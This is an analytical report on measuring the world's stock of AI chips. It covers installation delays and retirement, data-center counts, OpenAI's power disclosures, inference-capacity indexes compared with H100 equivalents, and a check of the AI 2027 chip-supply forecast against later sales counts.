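The totals and growth rates so far describe chips sold. The totals overstate working capacity because the newest chips aren't running yet and owners may have switched off some of the oldest. At today's growth rates, chips that aren't running yet account for far more of the overstatement than retired ones.

### The running share under steady growth

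If chips take d years to start running and the stock of sold chips grows by a factor of G each year, today's running stock equals the sold stock of d years ago:

running share = G^(−d)

The stock of chips sold tripled in 2025, reaching 20 million H100e by the end of the year. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 3^(−0.25), or 76%, of that stock was running at the end of 2025, which is 15.2 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, the share is 3^(−0.5), or 58%, which is 11.5 million.

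Epoch AI bases its figures of about 16 and 12 million on actual sales instead of the formula. Subtracting the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025 leaves 15.5 million, and also subtracting the 3.9 million sold in the third quarter leaves 11.6 million, so the two methods agree.

Companies whose holdings grow faster have a smaller share of their chips running. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to start running, with a median of one quarter. It estimates that 69% of Google's computing power and 74% of Meta's was running at the end of 2025, after Google's holdings had grown about 3.7-fold that year and Meta's 2.8-fold.

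Delays also vary from chip to chip, so using a single typical delay is misleading. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If the stock of chips sold triples every year, the share that is running is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 56%. Applying a one-year delay to every chip gives only 33%, and applying the average delay of eight months gives 48%, which is also too low.

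### How long chips wait

There is little hard evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. The most useful figures come from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks." These figures suggest a delay of a quarter or less, but they exclude server assembly, which can happen after Nvidia records the sale.

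Technical problems can delay many buyers at once. In early 2025, overheating in racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips reportedly delayed many installations by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. The share of sold chips that were running was probably unusually low in the first half of that year.

The best-known statement about chips waiting for power came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on a podcast in late 2025. Microsoft probably did have such chips, but he didn't say how many. TechRadar reported that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he says only that a company that can't build fast enough close to power "may actually have" such chips. According to the transcript in Wccftech, he then called this "my problem today" and said he was short of "warm shells," meaning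 buildings with power ready for the chips.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, also said that power was plentiful and that the challenge was the building, or "powered shell," according to Quartz's *CoreWeave stock sinks 9% after weak outlook offsets big AI deals*. CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, or about 3% at the midpoints, because one developer was behind schedule (Fortune, 2025).

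The late building also reduced CoreWeave's spending. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was $1.9 billion, less than expected, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026*. If a late building makes a company postpone buying chips, sales fall along with installations, and the gap between sold and running chips needn't widen. Epoch AI similarly argues that buyers across the industry may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply but can't afford to do so indefinitely, so a lasting shortage of buildings would eventually reduce sales. Strong sales are therefore some evidence against a severe backlog in the recent past, but they can't rule out one that is just starting.

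One quarter seems a reasonable central assumption for the delay. The true delay is more likely to be longer than shorter, because CoreWeave's figure covers only part of the wait and CoreWeave specializes in installing chips quickly.

### Retired chips

Retirement follows the same formula, with a chip's life of L years in place of the delay:

retired share = G^(−L)

| Yearly growth of the stock | Chips last 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
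|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 times | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2 times | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 20% | 9% |

With growth of 2.5 times a year and a four-year chip life, a one-quarter installation delay removes 20% of the sold stock, and retirement removes only 3%. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the delay would remove 10% and retirement 20%. The assumed chip life therefore matters much more to a forecast when growth is slower.

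The retired share would take years to reach the values in the bottom row, because G is the average growth over the last L years. For example, the chips more than four years old at the end of 2028 will be those sold by the end of 2024, about 6.7 million H100e, however fast sales grow after that.

### How long do chips last?

The case for a short life is mainly that newer chips do more with the same electricity. The next table uses IT power, which covers the chips, servers and networking but not the cooling. The figures come from Epoch AI's estimates for common server designs:

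| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | 2,900 W |
| H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 1,450 W |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 1,330 W |
| B300 (in GB300) | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 880 W |
| B200 (in GB200) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 830 W |

A company short of electricity could get about 3.5 times as much computing power by replacing its A100s with B200s, and nearly 1.8 times as much by replacing its H100s. The price of a one-year H100 rental also fell, from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. According to Wccftech, Nadella doesn't want to buy too much of any one Nvidia generation, which makes sense if he expects each one to become outdated quickly.

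However, buyers sign long contracts. SemiAnalysis describes five-year rentals as typical, and Meta's 2025 deal with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031. Rents have also recovered, rising about 30% in the first months of 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, where about 200,000 of the 230,000 chips are Hoppers. Those Hoppers were less than two years old, so the deal is weak evidence about a chip's fifth or sixth year. And a long contract commits the customer to keep paying even if the chip stops being competitive.

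Much of the disagreement is over whether power or money is scarcer. In August 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI cites, an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and a B200 in a GB200 rack for $3.30. The power for one H100 can run 0.7 of a B200, which would earn $2.29 an hour, 99 cents more than the H100. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so new hardware to use one H100's share of the power would cost about $38,000, or 86 cents an hour over five years. An owner with no spare power would therefore roughly break even by scrapping working H100s for B200s, and would probably lose money after paying interest. An owner with spare power would do better to keep the old chips and add new ones.

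At those prices, a service life of four years looks a bit short for an H100. Owners would have more reason to replace it if new chips were better or the power shortage were worse, and less reason if old chips rented for more.

### Counting supercomputers

Researchers can also look for chips in data centers instead of starting from sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiled a dataset of over 500 systems, mainly from company announcements, an existing list of supercomputers and a database of AI models. The dataset includes a system if, when it started running, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time.

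They estimated that they had found 10–20% of the world's capacity, based on several comparisons:

- Their confirmed systems contained 1.2 million chips, or 9–13% of the 9.6–13.1 million that makers had produced.
- They had found about 43% of Meta's H100s, but none of Apple's. Across eight large companies, they had found about 15%.
- In China, they had found 10–20% of the computing power that the market research firm IDC reported.

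Coverage was low partly because companies have little reason to publicize anything but their largest systems. It was also uneven. The dataset included less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google mostly used in its own data centers.

Epoch AI's later sales data give another way to check the estimate. The American, Chinese and European Union systems in the dataset added up to about 1 million H100e in March 2025. Assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, the chips running then were roughly those sold by the end of 2024, or 6.7 million H100e. The dataset therefore covered about 15% of the total, which is in the middle of the range.

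### Counting from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI launched a database of large data centers in November 2025, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and then estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

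At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Many sites under 100 megawatts may also be missing from the data.

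To convert a site's power to H100e, Epoch AI usually has to guess which chips the site contains from what its owner was buying a quarter earlier, so most sites' power per H100e is an assumption. For instance, Epoch AI's database lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at 636 megawatts and 769,000 H100e, or 827 watts per H100e, the same as for a B200 in the table above.

The share of the world's computing power that the database covers has risen quickly:

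| Date | Estimated coverage |
|---|---:|
| End of March 2026 | 26% |
| Mid-September 2026 (86 sites) | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 46% |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September figure. Much of the rise must come from finding more sites, so growth in the database's total would overstate growth in the world total. The latest estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

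These percentages can't be used to test the one-quarter delay, because Epoch AI uses that delay to calculate them. Epoch AI got its 26% by dividing the 5.2 million H100e running at known sites by the 20.2 million sold through 2025.

The database does give a rough minimum for the running stock. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest averaged about 910 watts per H100e, and if the others were similar, all 99 held about 17 million H100e. That is roughly 40% of the 42 million that companies would have sold by the end of September if sales followed the trend. It rules out a huge overcount of sales, but not one of 20 or 30%. (Running chips aren't always busy, either. Average power use at these sites is typically 60–80% of capacity.)

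An outside count of construction suggests that data center buildings are scarce. Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, put the data center capacity under construction worldwide at over 23 gigawatts at the end of September 2025. If sales followed the trend, companies sold about 26 million H100e over the following year, which would need 22–26 gigawatts at 850–1,000 watts each. Those chips would fill nearly all of the capacity under construction, some of which was meant for ordinary computing. The comparison is loose because owners can also put chips in existing buildings or in ones they start later.

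### The largest site and the world total

Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest single data center at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Its IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in computing power per watt.

Neither record measures how fast the world total is growing. If ten companies each own a site with 100,000 H100e and build a second, identical one, the world total doubles but the record stays the same. If one company instead moves all its chips to a single campus, the record rises without any change in the total.

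The largest site has held only a small part of the world's running stock. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 470,000 at the end of 2025. Each was about 3% of the running stock at the time, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The size of the largest site could therefore barely change for a year while the world's stock more than doubled.

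The seven-month figure is also imprecise because it is based on ten records. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates of the sites to reflect its uncertainty about them, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. That range includes the growth rates of both the world's stock and the quarterly additions to it.

Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of the ten leading supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to early 2025. This is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for quarterly additions, but the two figures match by coincidence.

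### OpenAI's disclosed power

OpenAI's chief financial officer has published the company's computing capacity in gigawatts for three years, which allows a check based on chips in use. The power figures come from Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and the H100e from Epoch AI, which treats the power as year-end capacity:

| End of | Power | H100e | Power per H100e |
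|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 W |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,550 W |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,090 W |

Computing power per watt improved by 43% in 2025. It improved by about 25% in 2024, but that figure is unreliable because the 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the general improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, and Pilz and colleagues found 34% a year for leading supercomputers.

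The 43% is an estimate that depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI's new chips had the same mix as Nvidia's sales some time earlier. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts and 1.36 million H100e in 2025, or about 960 watts per H100e. For a combination of H100s and B200s to average that, B200s must provide about four-fifths of the added computing power. If OpenAI received its Blackwell chips later than Epoch AI assumes, the improvement was smaller.

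A better test uses OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI divides spending rates by rental prices and gets 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. The 2025 figure is only 6% below the estimate based on power.

The 2024 figures differ by about 30%, and the power estimate is more believable. Running 506,000 H100e on 0.6 gigawatts would leave under 1,200 watts per H100e, but an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and an A100 needs twice as much per H100e. The more efficient Blackwell chips had barely started selling, so they can't explain the difference. Either the spending method overestimates OpenAI's computing power in 2024, or OpenAI had more power than it disclosed.

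Friar also doesn't specify whether the gigawatts include cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they are IT power. If they do include cooling, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The estimate of 1.64 million H100e based on spending makes that lower figure less likely.

The power a company has under contract can exceed the power it uses. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) reports that the company has already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about a fifth of that amount.

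The world's chips seem to need about as much power per H100e as OpenAI's. The 10 gigawatts and 15 million H100e that The Decoder reported in January 2026 work out to about 670 watts per H100e for the chips alone. Multiplying by 1.74, Epoch AI's allowance for servers and networking, gives about 1,160 watts. At that rate, the 16 million H100e running under a one-quarter delay would need about 19 gigawatts of IT power, and the 12 million running under a two-quarter delay would need about 14 gigawatts. A reasonably complete count of power at AI data centers could therefore show which delay is more accurate.

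## Measuring inference speed instead of peak operations

Even a chip that is running may do only a small fraction of the arithmetic it is rated for. When a model generates text, the chip often can't read its memory fast enough to keep its processor busy, and H100e doesn't measure memory.

### Why memory limits text generation

An AI model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip applies each weight it reads to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. During decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the active weights (those the model uses for that token) and the KV cache, which stores results from all the earlier text. The chip does little arithmetic with each byte it reads.

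Users served together can share one reading of the weights, but each user has a separate KV cache. Epoch AI gives the sizes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Each token needs only 32 billion of them, but a large group of users needs nearly all of them at every step. At 4 bits each, the trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. The cache for a conversation of 8,500 tokens takes about 265 megabytes, so one of 128,000 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes. At that length, the caches of 125 users together take up about as much memory as the weights.

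A simple rule gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a given task:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak operations per second and memory bandwidth × operations per byte

When an H100 runs a model with 8-bit weights, each weight is one byte, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each user. If we ignore the KV cache, the H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes of weights a second from memory, so with one user it can do at most 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. With 50 users it can reach 335 trillion, or 17%. It would need about 295 users to reach its peak, and their caches might not fit in its memory.

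Power measurements are consistent with this. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of AI hardware and found that Nvidia's GPUs tend to draw only 45–60% of their thermal design power during decoding. AMD's MI300 and some of the newer designs drew 75–100%, so waiting for memory doesn't always show up as low power use.

### The H20

Nvidia's H20, its weakened chip for China, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it can read 4 trillion bytes a second, which is 1.19 times as many as an H100. The rule gives these speeds for the two chips, in trillions of operations per second:

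| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6.7 | 8 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 168 | 200 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 335 | 296 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 670 | 296 | 0.44 |
| 600 | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |

The H20 is faster up to about 88 operations per byte, which in the example above means up to 44 users at once. Beyond that the H100 is faster, which makes the H20 a poor chip for training.

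Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024. They count as 144,000 H100e by 8-bit operations but 1.15 million by memory bandwidth. Rating just these chips by bandwidth would raise the estimate of China's stock at the end of 2025 from about 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100e. Total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, also leaves out memory, so it has the same weakness.

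### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Memory bandwidth is also an incomplete measure, because a chip needs enough memory to hold the weights and caches, and large models have to run on several chips that constantly exchange data. In November 2026, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. The index covers agentic inference, in which AI agents call tools and reuse a growing context.

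The unit is the GB300, a B300 chip in a rack-scale system, instead of the H100. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two of the results:

- A GB300 has about 25 times the agentic inference capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.
- A GB300 in a rack of 72 connected chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

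Together, these imply that a B300 in a server of eight is worth about 13 H100s.

The GB300 reads memory 2.4 times as fast as the H100 and has 3.5 times as much of it. Its 4-bit speed is 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit speed. None of its main specifications is close to 25 times the H100's, but these advantages can multiply to produce a factor that large, as a simplified calculation (not Li's own) shows.

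Suppose each system runs one copy of Kimi K2.6, and every user has a context of 128,000 tokens and expects at least 35 tokens a second. The weights and every user's cache must then fit in memory, and the system must read all of them within 1/35 of a second.

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. After the 500 gigabytes of weights, 140 are left, enough for 35 users at 4 gigabytes each. In 1/35 of a second, the eight chips can read 766 gigabytes. Subtracting the weights leaves 266, enough for 66 users, so the amount of memory is the tighter limit. The memory sizes for the other two systems come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*:

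| System | Users who fit in memory | Users the bandwidth allows | Users per chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 H100s | 35 | 66 | 4.4 |
| 8 B300s | 411 | 332 | 42 |
| 72 GB300s | 4,879 | 3,989 | 55 |

In this calculation, a GB300 serves almost 13 times as many users as an H100, mainly because the weights fill most of the H100s' memory. The GB300s' larger group also helps, since 72 chips can share a single copy of the weights. The calculation ignores arithmetic and communication, which may explain some of the remaining difference from Li's figure.

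The result depends heavily on the setup. If the weights took up 50 gigabytes instead of 500, the GB300's advantage would fall from 13 times to 3. If 16 H100s shared the large model, it would fall to about 4.5 times, although the slower network between servers would offset some of the H100s' gain. So the figure of 25 H100s applies to large models and long contexts on particular systems, and a GB300 running a small chatbot is worth far fewer.

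### Why inference capacity grew faster

Li combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents (4.6 divided by 2.6).

Faster memory alone probably can't explain this. Epoch AI estimated in May that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, so bandwidth per unit of computing power was growing only 1.2-fold a year. The rest must come from larger memories, larger groups of connected chips and possibly 4-bit arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies also credits the shape of the workload and the serving software. But the index keeps the workload fixed, as Nexithon points out, so a change in workload can't have contributed.

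Much of the growth could simply reflect the arrival of Blackwell racks. Imagine a stock that contains only H100s and GB300 racks. If a GB300 has 25 times the agentic capacity of an H100 and 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, each H100e of GB300s does ten times the agentic work of an H100e of H100s. If GB300s rose from 30% to 62% of the stock's H100e in a year, agentic capacity per H100e would rise by:

(0.38 + 0.62 × 10) ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 10) ≈ 1.8

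The shares are invented, but they are plausible for a period when most of Nvidia's new chips were Blackwells. They also show why it is risky to extrapolate the 4.6-fold growth. Once GB300s make up 62% of this hypothetical stock, replacing every remaining H100 would raise capacity per H100e by only a further factor of 1.5. After that, agentic capacity would grow no faster than H100e until a better system arrived.

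Nvidia's Rubin may again widen the gap between inference capacity and H100e. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which a Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on agentic coding. Rubin's 8-bit speed is only 3.5 times the GB300's. The 30-fold gain is a vendor's best case, but even a third of it would widen the gap.

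### Measured speeds

Several organizations now measure inference directly. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested Nvidia's GB300 racks against the B200, the H100 and AMD's MI355X. According to a summary of the results on the forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks achieve up to about 100 times the throughput of a well-tuned H100 system when users need very fast answers, and produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the Hopper generation. According to the same summary, the benefit of connecting 72 chips shrinks at the very highest speeds, because so few users share the system that eight chips are enough.

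Those tests used prompts of fixed length. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays agentic coding sessions and runs on more than 1,000 chips. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AgentX's first dataset came from 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Long contexts like the one in the calculation above are therefore normal for coding agents.

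A benchmark from Artificial Analysis counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while keeping each one fast enough. NVIDIA reported that in the first results, GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Hopper systems. This allows a rough check of the index. A GB300 needs about 1.5 times the IT power of an H100, so Li's factor of 25 per chip is equivalent to about 16 per megawatt. The two figures are reasonably close, given that 20 is the top of a range and some Hopper chips have more memory than the H100. Using InferenceX data, NVIDIA separately puts the GB300's performance per megawatt at up to 50 times Hopper's.

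In all of these results, the GB300's advantage in this kind of work is much larger than 2.5. Its exact size is unclear, partly because speed for each user trades off against total output. Nexithon Technologies describes November tests by the benchmarking group MLCommons in which a Rubin system handling five simultaneous requests produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, total output rose 61-fold to 48,929 tokens a second, but the speed of each request fell by four-fifths to 32 tokens a second.

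Software also has a large effect on inference speed. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes a system that automatically optimized the code for running one model on B200s. The optimized code reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a popular free serving program, and the B200s outperformed every comparable published GB300 result. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, keeping old KV caches in shared storage instead of recomputing them let the same eight B300s produce 3.7 times as many tokens. Both gains are larger than the difference in 8-bit speed between an H100 and a B200.

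The ranking of chips also changes with the task. Golden and colleagues found that the best hardware depended on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests handled together. Trainium3, which Amazon submitted to AgentX in late November, delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 rack in preview results, according to Faisal. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which describes a university team's agentic benchmark, does not name a winner because the cheapest chip and the fastest "are rarely the same."

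### Should the index replace H100e?

The best argument for H100e is that anyone can reproduce it from a chip count and a datasheet. The result stays the same when new models or better software come out. An inference index has to assume a typical model and context length, and both change quickly. Updating these assumptions could change past growth rates as well as the current total, even if no estimate of chip sales changed.

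H100e also suits training better, and about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to training and research. Some inference depends mainly on arithmetic too. A server can process new prompts while it generates answers for other users, which uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. In Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack with 8,000-token prompts, memory is the bottleneck up to about 870 simultaneous users, and arithmetic is beyond that. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 130 users.

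However, that model assumes chips reach their peak arithmetic speed and bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted it to 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth, which makes memory the bottleneck more often. Agents also reuse most of their context from one request to the next, so a server that caches it has much less prefill to do.

The case for replacing H100e is that its errors for inference are large and all in one direction. It undervalues new racks relative to old chips, so it understated a year's growth in agentic capacity by almost half. It also makes H20s look nearly useless, even though they are good at generating text. The problem may get worse as designers make more specialized chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that different agents and models need very different amounts of memory per unit of arithmetic, and that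 hardware will diversify to match.

Switching to memory bandwidth would be simple but would create new errors. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chip has no high-bandwidth memory. It keeps its data on the processor itself and moves 150 trillion bytes a second, almost 19 times as much as a B200. A world total of high-bandwidth memory would leave it out.

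H100e is still the best unit for measuring the world's stock of chips. It doesn't change with the workload, as an inference index does, and it can include chips such as Groq's, which a total of high-bandwidth memory leaves out. But it is a bad measure of how many agents the stock can run. An index like Li's is clearly better for that, provided that anyone quoting it also gives the model size, the context length and the speed each user receives.

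### The supply of tokens and the demand for them

In May 2026, before the index existed, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumed that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72. These 3.4 million chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. After the adjustment for real test runs, their combined capacity was:

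| Prompt length | Output tokens per second |
|---:|---:|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Demand is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI used several proxies. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, which probably includes input tokens. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, that is about 130 million output tokens a second. The research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second, or roughly 560 million output tokens at the same ratio. Blackwell chips could easily have handled either amount with short or medium prompts, but they could not have handled the total for all providers with long prompts.

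To gauge future demand, Epoch AI looked at heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converted to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest prompts, the chips could supply 500 million a second, which is less than most of that range.

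This comparison probably overstates the shortage, because it mixes different kinds of requests. The Meta figure is based on 25 input tokens for every output token, and the supply figure of 500 million is based on 128. AgentX's median request has about 320. At that ratio, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would contain about a twelfth as many output tokens, and the low end of the demand range would fall from 200 million a second to roughly 15 million. The Apple figure would also fall, since the engineers would spend more of their $300 on input. Supply might also be higher, because Epoch AI didn't count the savings from reusing caches across an agent's requests.

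Other assumptions make supply look too large. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't running yet, and AI companies use many of the others for training and research. But the estimate omits about 60% of the world's computing power, which makes supply look too small, although older chips are much less efficient at inference.

The evidence for a general shortage at the end of 2025 is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that demand is growing faster than supply. Tokens processed at Google and across all providers both grew about tenfold in a year, and even the 4.6-fold growth Li later found for agentic capacity is less than half that. But nobody outside the companies knows how many of the new tokens came from small models, which need far less computing power per token than Kimi K2.6. Individual companies can run short well before the world does. Anthropic, for instance, had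 already cut some users' quotas at peak hours by May. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

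## Two earlier forecasts compared with what happened

Two public forecasts of AI chip supply are old enough to compare with the counts. Epoch AI published one in August 2024, well before it had a database of chip sales, and Romeo Dean wrote the other for AI 2027 in April 2025. Dean and Epoch AI both assumed that packaging and memory would limit production, but production has so far grown faster than either expected.

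### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean forecast that the world's stock would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He gives the rate as 2.25 times a year. (Tenfold growth over that period is closer to 2.3 times a year, but the figures are rounded.)

The rate is the product of two yearly growth factors: 1.35 for chip performance per unit of area and 1.65 for the total chip area produced. Dean uses area instead of the number of chips, so a B200, which has about twice the silicon of an H100 and 2.5 times the speed, counts as two H100-sized chips that are each 1.25 times as fast.

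The figure of 1.35 is a historical trend from Epoch AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to have six times the speed of an H100 and 2.4 times the area. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of area after three years, or growth of about 1.35 times a year.

Dean derived the 1.65 from growth in packaging and memory capacity. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow at the same rate. Both kinds of capacity had reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean expected them to double every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller stacks of memory are harder to make, which gave a result close to the suppliers' 1.6.

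| Year | Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | Area made, in millions of H100-sized chips | Computing power made, million H100e | Stock at year end, million H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.66 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 1.22 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 1.64 | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 2.4 | 25 | 60 | 100 |

The trend alone would give a speed of 2.2 in 2027. Dean raised it to 2.4 because in the AI 2027 scenario AI helps design chips by then. He expected the supply of processor wafers to limit chip production only after 2027, slowing its growth to about 1.25 times a year.

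Dean labels this part of the forecast "uncertain but informed" and gives single figures without ranges, so readers can't tell whether his error was larger than he expected.

### Does AI 2027 count the same thing as Epoch AI?

Dean converts chips to H100 equivalents by total processing performance, which has no fixed number format, while Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speed. The two measures give nearly the same ratios for most chips sold through 2025.

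Dean and Epoch AI also count slightly different sets of chips. Dean sets a minimum performance that excludes the H20 and Google's TPU v5e, but he includes Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which Epoch AI doesn't track. These differences are too small to explain much of any gap before 2026.

Once Rubin chips are counted, the total will depend on how an H100 equivalent is defined. Dean expected a Rubin to be worth six H100s, based on 16-bit speed. The actual chip is worth 8.8 by either his measure or Epoch AI's, but only 4.0 at 16 bits. If Rubins made up half (an illustrative share) of the 60 million H100e that Dean forecast for 2027, that would be 5 million chips at six H100e each. The same chips would count as 44 million H100e at 8 bits or 20 million at 16 bits, making the year's total 74 million or 50 million.

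### The forecast path and the later counts

The next table sets Dean's path beside the number of chips sold according to Epoch AI, with the later correction to Amazon's Trainium2:

| Date | AI 2027, million H100e | Later count, million H100e |
|---|---:|---:|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.3 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| September 2026 | 33 | 42 |

Both figures in the last row are approximate. The 33 million is based on the assumption that growth was steady between Dean's year-end figures, and the 42 million on the assumption that sales followed the recent trend.

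Dean's starting stock for March 2025 was only about 7% above the later count, but his figures for earlier years were much further off. He assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023. Epoch AI's sales for 2022, plus a generous allowance for older A100s, come to less than 0.7 million. He also overestimated Google. His total for 2023 includes 0.8 million H100e from companies other than Nvidia, mostly Google, while Epoch AI later counted only 0.19 million H100e of TPUs for that year. Over four-fifths of that was the TPU v5e, which falls below Dean's own minimum. (Epoch AI's data for 2023 leave out Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but they probably account for only part of the difference.)

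His figures for Nvidia were 1.2 million H100e for 2023 and about 3 million for 2024, close to the 1.1 million and 3.3 million in Epoch AI's data.

Dean's forecast growth rate was too low. He expected companies to add 11 million H100e in 2025, and they added about 13 million. He also overestimated the number of chips made before 2025 by about 2 million H100e, so the two errors offset each other and his total for the end of 2025 still looks accurate. Before he subtracts retired chips, his production figures add up to 20 million H100e, the same as Epoch AI's count, which doesn't subtract any.

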